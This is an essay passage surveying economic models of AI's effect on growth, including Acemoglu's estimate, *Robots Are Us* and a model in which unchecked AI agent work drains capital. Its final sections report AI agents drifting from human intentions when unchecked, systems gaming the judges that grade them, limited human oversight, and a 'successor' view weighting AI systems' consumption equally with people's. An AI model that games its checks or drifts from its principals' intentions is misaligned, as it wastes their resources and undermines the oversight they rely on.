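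The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of those technologies could perform every task, even in principle. But it does show that growth can stay ordinary when the price of one input falls dramatically.

The task model puts numbers on this. If some tasks with a cost share s become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, highlights a larger case, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour. If that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent.

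That surprisingly low figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. At 0.5, the same change would double output, and at 0.75 it would multiply output by eight. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is related but not the same. The second assumption is that all the resources AI displaces stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would be 2.4 times its old level even with an elasticity of 0.2. Accountants can't quickly retrain as electricians, so output in the first few years would probably be much nearer the low figure, but that figure is harder to defend over several decades.

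### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

For small improvements, economists can avoid arguing about the elasticity. Suppose a company spends 5 cents of every dollar on bookkeeping, and software makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The company saves one cent per dollar. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this to a whole economy:

gain in productivity ≈ share of total costs × proportional saving

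The result holds because firms have already chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, so a slight change in the mix makes almost no difference to their costs. When the price of an input falls a lot, firms gain more than the formula gives because they also use more of that input.

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that he limited AI's effects to about 5 percent of output and estimated a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years. That implies an average saving of roughly 14 percent on the affected work, because 5 percent of 14 percent is 0.7 percent. Higher productivity also makes more investment worthwhile. If capital earns a third of income, the extra investment raises the gain by half, to about 1.1 percent of GDP. Acemoglu's own estimates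 of the GDP gain were all under 2 percent.

Critics have disputed the inputs to Acemoglu's calculation, since the multiplication itself is hard to fault. Within months, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different choices of data and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth per year, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's version. Both calculations used evidence on what AI could do by early 2024, and both held the list of affected tasks roughly fixed for a decade. If AI affected half of all work and halved its cost, the same theorem would give a gain of at least 25 percent.

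Acemoglu kept the list short because he distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. A hard one, such as finding out why a patient keeps coughing, depends on a lot of context, and it may take months to learn whether anyone did it well. He argued that without a clear signal of success, AI can learn to imitate an average practitioner but not to do better. Anton Korinek answers that difficulty is a continuous scale and AI has steadily become able to do harder tasks, so those counted as hard in one year's estimate may be routine a few years later.

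The figures available in 2026 are inconclusive. In May, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics for now, since fewer than 10 percent of firms in most American sectors had adopted AI and pay gaps between occupations had not narrowed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), citing Acemoglu's 2025 work, calls the economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding disappointing so far. But Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the aggregate data, and now sees signs of AI in them. The 2024 estimate remains a fair account of what a limited tool would do, but it did not cover machines that can do most jobs.

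### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the opposite assumption, that computers can do every kind of economically valuable work. He still gets steady growth. In Restrepo's equation for a task, human work and computing power simply add up:

amount of task done = human work + (computing power used ÷ α)

Here α is the computing power needed to reproduce one unit of human work. It can be tiny for arithmetic and enormous for nursing, but it is always finite.

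Restrepo divides tasks into bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, which the economy can keep expanding without. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work permanently. Fortune (2026) quotes him suggesting that growth may not need a large share of today's jobs, and that nobody may ever bother to automate them. Live music might be an example, because the output of everything else could still grow without limit if the number of string quartets never rose again.

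Output eventually becomes a linear function of computing power and labour, so workers add to it as a fixed stock of extra computers would. A worker earns what it would cost to rent the computing power that could replace her. If replacing the entire workforce took a tenth as much computing power as the economy already had, workers would receive one eleventh of all income, or about 9 percent. That share approaches zero as computing power grows.

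Growth then depends on how fast the supply of computing power expands. Automating science makes technology advance in step with computing power, so growth can continue even while the population shrinks, but there is no singularity. In the previous section's condition for explosive growth, by contrast, a richer economy buys artificial researchers at an ever faster rate. In Restrepo's result, everything else grows at a steady rate if computing power does, but this would no longer follow if better technology and higher output made computing power grow faster and faster.

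Restrepo's distinction also exposes an assumption in the weak-links model. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so 3 percent of tasks that machines never learn are enough to slow long-run growth to the pace at which people improve. In Restrepo's terms, this holds only if those tasks are bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. Without electricians, construction would slow and so would almost everything else. But professional sport doesn't seem to be a bottleneck, because a shortage of footballers is unlikely to slow the production of other goods, such as chips.

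### The last few percent

The obvious reply is that the list of things AI cannot do keeps getting shorter. Growiec and colleagues cite a measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. Bayesian Investor argues that AI stopped being an ordinary kind of automation about ten years ago, when researchers moved from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over to other tasks. The data in Jones and Tonetti's study end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much change. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

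The next table uses the task model to show what such a forecast requires. It starts from the 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti's data. It uses their elasticity of 0.3 and assumes that labour keeps its share of income and that people get no better at their work.

| Tasks left to people | Output compared with 2023 | Years, if that share falls 1.7% a year | Years, if it falls 17% a year |
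|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.5 times | 37 | 3 |
| 5% | 7 times | 78 | 7 |
| 1% | 67 times | 172 | 16 |
| 0% | No fixed limit | Never | Never |

At the historical pace of automation, output grows by about 2.5 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent a year requires automation ten times as fast. The equations allow that. People had to invent earlier machines more or less one task at a time, but a single general-purpose system might well take over thousands of tasks at about the same time.

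The share of tasks that AI eventually automates matters even more than the pace of automation. If people always keep 5 percent of tasks, and those tasks are bottlenecks, output levels off at about seven times its 2023 level and then grows only as fast as people improve. If they keep 1 percent, it levels off at 67 times. Going from 95 to 99 percent automation therefore adds far more output than reaching 95 percent did. If people's share falls to zero, the limit disappears, and growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Economists and AI optimists can therefore agree about almost everything AI will be able to do and still disagree completely about long-run growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of their disagreement to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

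An economy can also approach a permanent limit quickly. If automation moved at ten times its old pace, an economy that was going to stall at seven times its present size would reach that size in seven years, and most people living through those years would call the growth explosive.

Bayesian Investor's argument is weakest where it moves from computer work to physical work. AI systems have passed medical licensing and bar exams, but AI Frontiers noted in May 2026 that robots still struggled to fold laundry. Bayesian Investor replies that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. That may be right, but ordinary engineering can be slow. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they finished a race across the desert in 2005.

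The law could also preserve some weak links. Software may read a scan better than a radiologist, but a hospital still needs a regulator to approve it, an insurer to pay for it and somebody to hold liable when it misses a tumour. Rules that require a human signature would keep that task from being automated, however well machines could do it. The signers' wages would rise as other tasks got cheaper, giving their employers a growing incentive to get the rules changed.

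Growiec and colleagues express the two positions in one pair of equations. Output requires both physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. If people and AI are complements, AI remains a tool, its share of income tends to zero, and human work continues to limit growth. If AI can substitute for people in every essential task, physical capital, including computers and robots, becomes the scarce input. Bayesian Investor likewise expects the weak links after 2030 to be inputs such as energy. A shortage of things people can build limits growth only to the extent that saving and construction are slow.

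None of these models contains a mechanism for a bust. Jones and Tonetti have the economy invest 20 percent of output every year, whatever happens to wages or profits. Growiec and colleagues leave saving decisions unspecified and expect households to save enough to keep output growing. In Restrepo's model, output keeps rising with computing power while the labour share goes to zero, and Acemoglu's calculation gives a single small, permanent gain. The most pessimistic long-run result in any of them is Jones and Tonetti's growth of 0.5 percent a year. For output to fall, a model needs something that reduces investment as the boom proceeds, such as a drop in the wages people save from.

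## Boom then decline: falling wages, saving and demand

In the models described so far, somebody always reinvests part of the gains from growth. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption. In its model, people save only out of wages, so a technology that eventually lowers wages also lowers investment, and the economy can end up poorer than if nobody had invented it. In Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, output can instead fall because machine owners save too much and workers can't afford what the machines produce. Neither model uses Lotka-Volterra equations, and in their basic forms both describe one decline to a lower level.

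### Better robots, lower wages

The idea goes back to *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012), which describes smart machines that replace young, unskilled workers and help older, skilled ones. Young people then earn less, so they invest less in machines and in their own skills, and the next generation starts work in a poorer economy. Sachs and Kotlikoff concluded that every later generation could be worse off. Economists call technical progress with this result "immiserating growth".

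Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, worked out the simplest case. Theirs is an overlapping-generations model, in which people work and save when young, spend everything when old and leave nothing to their heirs. Firms can make the economy's only good in two ways, either with workers and ordinary machines or with robots alone. Savers buy whichever kind of equipment pays more. When robots improve, savers buy fewer of the machines that workers use, so each worker produces less and earns less:

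wage ∝ Θ^(−ε/(1−ε))

Θ is the output of one robot, and ε is the share of income that goes to machines in firms that employ people. If ε is a third, doubling the productivity of robots lowers the wage by 29 percent. Each dollar saved for old age now pays out twice as much, but that helps only in proportion to how much people save. For someone who saves 20 percent of her pay, the two changes together are as bad as losing 19 percent of her lifetime consumption. The general condition for immiserating growth is

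ε/(1−ε) > saving rate

With an ε of a third, people have to save more than half their pay before better robots make later generations better off.

People already working just before the improvement gain in any case, because they earn the old wage and retire on the new return. In this example, they end up about 15 percent better off. Sachs and colleagues show that a government could spread the gain by taxing retirees' capital income and compensating the young for their lost wages. Total output rises when robots improve, so every generation can be better off.

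They also studied an economy with a second good that robots cannot make. Small improvements in robots could still harm later generations in this economy, but beyond a certain threshold further improvements helped them, and the economy could even grow indefinitely. This weakens the case for applying the pessimistic result to transformative AI, which would be a very large improvement.

### Corn, prayers and code

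*Robots Are Us* applies the same idea to software. Its economy has two goods, which the authors call corn and prayers. Corn stands for everything that machines can make, and people can either eat it or invest it as capital. Prayers stand for personal services that only people can provide. Low-tech workers produce only prayers, while high-tech workers can either produce prayers or write code. Machines make corn from capital and code, without any other labour. In the main simulation,

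corn = √(capital × code)

code = δ × last period's code + new code

next period's capital = saving of the young − value of the old code they buy

A period is a generation of 30 to 40 years. The retention rate δ is the fraction of code that is still useful one period later. The young save a fixed fraction of their pay, called the saving propensity, regardless of the interest rate they expect. Capital doesn't wear out in this model, but retired people sell all of theirs and spend the money, so each generation has to buy the whole capital stock out of its wages.

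The simulation starts with δ at zero, so coders have to write all their code afresh in each generation. δ then jumps to 0.7 and stays there. Coders, who had earned only the rent for the immediate use of their code, can now also sell the rights to its future use. Their pay rises, and high-tech workers move from producing prayers to coding. Prayers become scarcer and more expensive, so the people who still produce them earn more too. In the main simulation, the two kinds of worker are equally good at producing prayers, and everyone's pay rises by 7.6 percent.

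Higher pay means more saving, which in some runs adds to capital and prolongs the boom. In the main simulation, however, capital starts to fall immediately because the young put so much of their savings into rights to old code.

Each new generation of coders has to compete with the code the previous one left behind. Benzell and colleagues give the example of Junior, the computer chess champion of 2013. Junior could already beat every living player, so nobody needed to pay a programmer for another program that could. As old code piles up, the rent for code falls and high-tech workers go back to producing prayers, which lowers the price of prayers and everyone else's pay. The young then save less, so the next generation has less capital. Code is worth less when there is less capital to use with it, so pay falls again. The decline slows and eventually stops, because some code still has to be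 replaced in every generation and people always want prayers.

| | Saving propensity 0.2 | Saving propensity 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| Income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Pay in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital | −65% | −35.8% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110% | +78% |

Every figure is a change from the level before the shock. Income peaks one period after the shock, so the boom lasts about a generation. The 65 percent fall in capital takes six periods, or 180 to 240 years. People who are young when the shock arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2 percent of lifetime consumption, and those born in the long run lose 16.5 percent.

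Capital falls much further than pay because lower pay reduces what the young save, and they spend part of those savings on rights to old code. Suppose they originally saved 100 bushels of corn, all of it as capital. In the model's long-run solution, pay measured in corn is 43 percent lower, so they save only about 57 bushels. They spend 22 of those on code rights, which leaves 34 or 35 for capital. Lower pay therefore accounts for about two thirds of the fall in capital, and spending on code rights accounts for the rest.

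These figures come from the October 2018 revision, and the January 2019 version repeats them. The original draft of February 2015 reported that income rose 13 percent and then fell to 28 percent below its starting point. The April 2017 version gave a rise of 16 percent and a final loss of 13 percent. The simulated economy barely changed between versions, and capital falls by 65 percent in all of them, but Benzell and colleagues changed how they measured income. In the long run people have 28 percent less corn and 27 percent more prayers, so the change in income depends on how much the extra prayers count. The 2015 draft valued everything in corn, while the later figure of 4.2 percent allows for prayers becoming 43 percent cheaper. With either measure, the fall in capital and the loss to later generations are more informative than the change in income.

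### How much saving prevents the decline

A saving propensity of 0.2 gives a decline and one of 0.85 gives lasting gains, so it matters which is closer to reality. Benzell and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that 0.2 may look very low. They respond that capital in their starting economy earns only 1.02 percent a year, far less than in the United States, which would mean that their model has too much capital, if anything. The 1.02 percent figure seems to be a mistake, because the return in their model is 166 percent per period, or about 3.3 percent a year compounded over 30 years.

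The amount of capital is a better defence for them. The next table shows solutions to their equations for other saving propensities, with everything else unchanged and each period taken as 30 years.

| Saving propensity | Capital before the shock, in years of income | Income in the long run | Welfare of later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | −4% | −17% |
| 0.3 | 7 | about the same | −10% |
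| 0.4 | 9 | +3% | −4% |
| 0.5 | 11 | +6% | +1% |
| 0.85 | 19 | +17% | +16% |

American capital is worth three and a half years of output by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. The pessimistic run starts fairly close to that, while the optimistic run starts with more than five times as much. The table also shows that national income can end up higher while later generations are worse off, as happens at a saving propensity of 0.4. People in that economy earn less when young, and the higher return on their savings in old age doesn't fully make up for the lower pay.

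The assumption about code is harder to defend. A retention rate of 0.7 over a generation means companies have to replace only about 1 percent of their code each year. Benzell and colleagues say nobody knows the true rate. They note that American tax rules give licensed software a useful life of three years and let companies spread the cost of custom software over fifteen, but that some nuclear reactors still run programs more than 50 years old. If companies had to replace 5 percent a year, the retention rate would be about 0.2. With the saving propensity also at 0.2, the model gives a long-run loss of less than 1 percent of income and about 3 percent of welfare. AI systems that updated themselves could make code last much longer, but so far companies have usually replaced AI models within a few years.

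The effect also depends on the kind of improvement. If a new tool lets living coders write more code per hour, and the code lasts no longer than before, every generation gains. The harm comes from code that outlives the people who wrote it, because it competes with the work of later coders and no one is paid a wage for it that they could save.

The result also depends on how easily code and capital replace each other. If they are perfect substitutes, extra code doesn't lower the value of new code, so coders' pay doesn't fall and there is no decline. If machines instead need capital and code in fixed proportions, the economy can collapse completely. Benzell and colleagues prove this for a version in which corn is the only good and everyone writes code. For example, if each generation writes one unit of code and a generation of well-paid coders can save enough capital to run two units, a retention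 rate of 0.7 gives a stock of 1 unit in the first generation, 1.7 in the second and 2.19 in the third. The third generation has more code than its capital can run, so additional code is worthless and coders earn nothing. They can't save, so the fourth generation has no capital, and output is zero from then on. With a retention rate below 0.5, the stock would never reach two units and there would be no collapse.

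Output disappears only in this version, and only because people have no other way to earn a living. In the main model, they can always go back to producing prayers.

A change in what people buy can make the decline worse. In another run, with a saving propensity of 0.7, people raise the share of their spending that goes to corn from half to three quarters just as code becomes more durable. More high-tech workers become coders, people eat corn that they would otherwise have invested, and capital eventually falls by 85.8 percent. The corresponding fall in income was 48 percent in the 2015 draft, 4 percent in 2017 and 30.3 percent in 2018, so its exact size means little. But a fall makes sense, because people who spend more of their money on what machines make have less to spend on other people's work.

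With the same saving propensity but no change in tastes, the shock can reverse the pay gap between high-tech and low-tech workers. If the two groups need each other to produce prayers, high-tech pay first jumps 26 percent but ends 18.1 percent below its original level, while low-tech pay ends 10.8 percent above its own original level. Both groups are still better off in the long run because their savings earn more.

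### Free code and repeated cycles

All of these runs assume that only one firm can use a given piece of code at a time and that the firm must pay for it. Software is usually easy to copy, so Benzell and colleagues also tried a version in which any number of firms can use the same code (making it non-rival) and nobody can charge for it once it is a period old (making it non-excludable).

In this version the economy goes through what Benzell and colleagues call "damped oscillations", swings that get smaller until the economy settles down. One period after the shock, firms have a large stock of free code, and the number of firms more than doubles. They need few new coders, so 30.3 percent of coders leave for prayer. With fewer people writing code, the next period's stock is smaller, fewer firms can operate on free code alone, and firms hire more coders again. High-tech pay ends 23.4 percent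 lower. In the long run, high-tech workers are 9.7 percent worse off and low-tech workers 8 percent better off, though Benzell and colleagues say it is easy to find parameter values that harm both groups.

In the model, making all code open-source could backfire, because coders who can't sell the future use of their work write less code. If firms can copy code freely but must pay its author, everyone is 11.5 percent better off in the long run. That result depends on new firms being able to enter the market, which keeps additional code valuable. If a few companies could keep newcomers out, the decline could return.

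Cycles that don't die out appear only in an extension in the 2015 and 2017 versions that was later dropped. In it, firms can choose between a code-heavy production method and a capital-heavy one. By the fourth period, enough code has accumulated for firms to switch to the code-heavy method. This raises pay, and because people in this simulation save 90 percent of it, capital grows enough for firms to switch back one period later. Pay then falls, capital becomes scarce relative to code, and the cycle starts again. With less saving, firms would stay with the code-heavy method and there would be no cycle.

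Benzell and colleagues compare these swings to the long waves that the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff believed he had found in economic history, though they admit that the evidence for such waves is limited. Each period in the model lasts about 30 years, so even the shortest boom and bust would take about 60. The cycles come from firms changing their methods when relative costs change, which differs from the mechanism in predator-prey cycles. Code accumulates because people spend time writing it, and its growth equation has no term for capital that it has used up.

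### Selfish generations or dynasties

Most growth models describe households as dynasties, families that care about their descendants and plan as if they would live forever. If the households in *Robots Are Us* were dynasties, the decline would disappear.

A dynasty saves more whenever the return on capital is higher than the rate at which the family discounts the future. In the main simulation the return rises from about 3.3 to 5.1 percent a year because capital has become scarce. The selfish people in the model save 20 percent of their pay whatever the return, so they save less now that their pay has fallen. Dynasties would use their income from capital and code to buy more capital until the return fell back to 3.3 percent. In this model the return depends only on the amount of capital per unit of code, so capital would have to grow in step with code instead of shrinking by 65 percent.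 Pay would end up higher than before the shock, and the families that gained from the boom would pass some of the gain on to their descendants.

Benzell and colleagues accept this, and their 2017 version calls the selfish generations essential to the result. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, replies that dynasties are a convenient fiction. Economists like them because one immortal household is much easier to model than a series of generations, each looking after itself. He sees hardly any evidence that people in rich Western countries widely care for the next generation in this way, and points to the public debts and environmental damage that older people leave behind. The paper cites studies of whether relatives really share money and risks, several co-written by Kotlikoff, as strong evidence against dynasties.

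Most families probably don't behave like dynasties, but the model also assumes that nobody reinvests income from capital beyond their own lifetime. A minority who did so would be enough to change the long-run outcome. If some wealthy families keep reinvesting at 5 percent a year while everyone else spends their savings in old age, those families own a growing share of the capital, and the capital shortage gradually disappears. Most other people might still have low incomes, but output would not fall for lack of capital. Companies that retain their profits and governments that invest could have the same effect.

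Kotlikoff himself describes older people who own more than they can spend moving their capital offshore, where their descendants spend it over time. This would hurt the country losing the capital, but these people do leave something to their heirs. The capital also still exists abroad, so his account doesn't explain a worldwide shortage.

A simpler change would let selfish people adjust their saving to the interest rate. Benzell and colleagues argue that this would probably make the decline worse. When savings earn more, a person can put aside less and still have the same amount in retirement, and they cite evidence that this effect outweighs the incentive to save more. That is plausible for people saving towards a fixed standard of living in old age, but it has little bearing on very rich owners, who already save far more than they will ever need.

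Kotlikoff reports that one journal after another has rejected the paper as too conjectural. That criticism is fair for the numbers, which depend on round parameter values, but the mechanism is ordinary economics. The paper proposes taxing the workers who gain from the initial boom and investing the proceeds, which would keep capital and wages from falling. It warns against restricting the labour supply to raise wages, since that would reduce total pay and therefore saving.

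### Too few customers

Imas starts from a simpler worry. If machines do most of the work and wages collapse, who will buy what the machines make?

He illustrates it with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts, and everyone may be better off because fish is cheaper. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200 between them, so most of the machines stand idle.

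In the model behind this story, customers' spending sets the level of output. Households spend a certain amount whatever their income, called baseline spending, plus a fraction of each dollar they earn. If firms produce exactly what people buy,

output = baseline spending / (1 − fraction of income spent)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar of income and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60 percent, the average is 62 cents, which leaves 38 cents unspent. Output equals baseline spending, the part that doesn't depend on income, divided by this unspent share. If baseline spending is 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The average falls to 23.5 cents because nearly all income now goes to owners. Lower prices raise baseline spending only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output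 falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

The next table repeats the calculation for other labour shares, and for a case in which cheaper goods double baseline spending.

| Labour share | Output, baseline spending of 40 | Output, baseline spending of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 105 | 211 |
| 40% | 77 | 154 |
| 20% | 61 | 121 |
| 5% | 52 | 105 |

If people want hardly anything more, output falls once the labour share drops below about 57 percent, but if lower prices and new products double what they want, output doesn't fall even when the labour share is 5 percent. Imas takes the idea of limited wants from the economist Luis Garicano, who uses the example of artificial light. Its price fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy because people need only so much of it. But people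 spent the savings on other things, and total output grew enormously. Total output would shrink only if owners wanted no more of anything.

The calculation also leaves out investment, a simplification that Imas then removes. In the basic model, owners save 80 cents of each extra dollar, and that money leaves the economy. In the version with investment, capital before AI is worth three years of output and firms invest 15 percent of output. After AI, households spend so little that firms would have to invest more than 50 percent of output to keep it at 100, which Imas thinks is unrealistic. If baseline spending stays the same and firms keep investing 15 percent of output, output falls to about 37. This slump is deeper than in the basic model because firms invest less as their sales fall.

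But if firms did invest half of output, capital worth 300 would gain 50 a year and lose 15 to depreciation, growing by about 12 percent a year. The same saving that causes Imas's slump funds the boom in the compounding models, where Erdil and Besiroglu welcome a saving rate of 40 percent. The disagreement is about whether owners would find enough worth building. Normally, when people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall until borrowing is cheap enough to close the gap. Imas's slump requires rates to stop falling before that point, for example because a central bank can't push them far below zero. It also requires that firms see no profit in building machines for each other, which is doubtful if machines can create demand for chips, energy and more machines, as Korinek has argued.

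So the decline in the model requires both owners who want nothing more and saving that investment cannot absorb. Imas concludes that AI will probably not make growth negative. He expects people to keep some jobs that depend on physical presence, trust or legal requirements, so the labour share should fall more slowly and less far than in his example. He doubts that the rich will ever have enough, because people keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and may do with treatments that extend life. New wants would also give firms a reason to invest. He expects voters to demand more social insurance or a share of the profits well before output starts to shrink. He thinks the forces in both his own model and *Robots Are Us* could slow growth, but he points out that each period in *Robots Are Us* is so long that governments and pension funds would have decades to respond.

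His arguments are strongest for the long run. A demand shortage lasting several years after a sudden wave of automation is much more plausible than a permanent one, because prices, interest rates and government budgets take time to adjust. Imas's equation is also a short-run tool. According to Benzell and colleagues, the American labour share fell by five or six percentage points between 1975 and 2014. With baseline spending unchanged, a drop from 60 to 55 percent would reduce output in the equation by 8 percent, yet the American economy grew substantially over those four decades.

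The remedies also differ between the two models. In *Robots Are Us* the economy suffers because people save too little, so it helps to give money to those who will invest it, whereas in Imas's model people save too much, so giving it to those who will spend it helps. Imas suggests that a public investment fund could do both by paying every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does, provided people could not sell their stakes.

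Interest rates would help to show whether an economy had too little saving or too much. In the main simulation of *Robots Are Us* they more than double, while in Imas's slump they fall as far as they can. Benzell and colleagues concede that real interest rates had fallen steadily since the mid-1980s, the opposite of what their model predicts, and suggest that another scarce input that neither capital nor code can replace might explain the difference.

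## Unchecked AI activity as a drain on investment

An economy can save plenty and still run short of capital if something uses up its savings before they become machines and buildings. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI could use up savings in this way. Firms would deploy huge numbers of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), and people could check only part of the results. Some of the unchecked work would look fine and use real resources without giving anyone what they wanted.

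They call this "Predator-Prey Capital Dynamics", with unchecked AI activity as the predator and the economy's surplus as the prey. But they give no equation for how AI activity grows by consuming the surplus, so this isn't a full predator-prey model. Their capital equation can produce slower growth, a lower plateau or complete collapse, depending on what happens to AI labour when capital runs short.

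### What people can afford to check

Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for every task. The cost of having an AI agent do it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is

cost of checking = expert's pay × delay / experience

The delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good. It may be milliseconds for faulty code that a computer rejects, or years for an investment in a start-up. Experience shortens the delay because an expert can often see what will go wrong before it happens.

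A firm uses an agent when the agent is cheaper than a worker, and it checks the agent's work when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Suppose an agent writes a program for $5 that would have cost $500 in wages, and a proper check by a senior engineer costs $150. A firm that will spend at most $100 on checking uses the program unchecked, even though the program and the check together would cost $155, less than a third of the $500 in wages.

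The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 80 percent of tasks and people can check 50 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points. The share of work that goes unchecked can be larger than the gap, because people can check some tasks that agents can't do. If only 40 percent of tasks are in both groups, another 40 percent are done by agents and go unchecked, which is half of what the agents do.

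There is good reason to think such a gap exists. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), checks that are cheap, reliable and hard to game exist only where a formal rule determines whether an answer is correct, as with mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Elsewhere developers rely on human raters or other AI models, and a system trained hard enough against such a judge learns to give wrong answers that the judge approves. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors.

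However, their bottleneck exists partly by definition. Once a check is automated, they count it as ordinary machine work, so human checking always means whatever is left over. They don't estimate how fast that remainder shrinks, which is an empirical question.

They expect the gap to widen because automation removes the routine work through which people become experts. In their simplest version,

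change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody replaces it with practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. The decline is slow. If experience fades by 5 percent a year, half of the loss takes 14 years. As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because each correction they record becomes training data.

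### From unchecked work to lost capital

Unchecked work does no harm if the agents do what people intended. The resource leak therefore depends on three quantities:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L

L is the quantity of AI labour, and v is the share of its work that people can check. Alignment, τ, measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches human intentions on a scale from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.9 and people can check half the work, the leak is 5 percent of AI labour.

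Alignment can decline too. In the paper's simplest version, it settles at

τ = T/(T + η × gap)

T is the share of human time spent on oversight, and η is the speed at which agents drift from human intentions when nobody checks them. If T and η are both 0.1, alignment is 77 percent at a gap of 0.3 and falls to 62.5 percent if the gap doubles. Catalini and colleagues have no estimate of η, so these percentages show only the direction of the effect.

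They then subtract the leak in the capital equation:

change in capital = output − consumption − leak − depreciation

dK/dt = Y − C − X − δK

In Restrepo's model, more computing power always means more output. Here, some computing power adds no output and takes resources away from consumption and investment.

The paper contains no numerical example of this equation, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose net investment (output minus consumption and depreciation) would be 10 percent of output without a leak. If the leak starts at 1 percent of output and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than output, it reaches 10 percent of output after ln(10)/0.10, or about 23 years, and capital stops growing.

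| How much faster the leak grows than output | Years until capital stops growing, leak starting at 1% of output | Leak starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 115 | 230 |
| 5 points | 46 | 92 |
| 10 points | 23 | 46 |
| 20 points | 12 | 23 |

In the 23-year case, the leak is only 5 percent of output in year 16, but it already halves net investment. By year 30 the leak is 20 percent of output. If capital is worth about three and a half years of output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, the capital stock is shrinking by almost 3 percent a year by then.

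A leak can outgrow output indefinitely only if AI labour also grows faster than output. If AI labour stays in proportion to output, the share of it that leaks has to rise tenfold over those 23 years, for example from 5 to 50 percent. At the same rate, it would reach 100 percent seven years later and could rise no further.

### When the leak stays small

The leak would disappear if people could check everything or if alignment were perfect, but Catalini and colleagues don't expect either. They think the leak can stay manageable if checking and alignment improve as fast as AI labour grows, so that output rises quickly enough to pay for the agents and for much higher human consumption.

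They also give a condition for a single additional agent to be worth having:

p × v > (1 − τ)(1 − v)

Here p is the amount that one unit of checked AI labour adds to output. If p is 1 and people check half the work, even badly aligned agents add more than they drain. If people check only a tenth, alignment has to be above 89 percent for this to hold. As AI labour becomes abundant, p falls and the required alignment rises, so a level of checking that was once enough may no longer be.

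To keep the condition satisfied, the paper recommends tools that reveal faults sooner, simulated training for junior staff, legal liability, and AI systems that become more cautious when unsupervised. It also recommends cryptographic records of how work was produced. Catalini has a background in this area. MIT Sloan, where he works, lists him as the founder of its Cryptoeconomics Lab and a co-creator of the digital currency Diem.

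### Parasite or successor

Whether the leak is a loss at all depends on whose welfare counts. Catalini and colleagues define total welfare as

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt

U(C) is the benefit people get from their consumption, V(X) is the benefit AI systems get from theirs, and r is the discount rate. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI systems' benefit counts. In the "parasite" view, λ is 0 because AI is a tool, and every resource that leaks is waste. The "successor" view sets λ to 1 and treats AI systems as humanity's descendants and the leaked resources as their inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without lowering total welfare, provided the AI systems gained enough.

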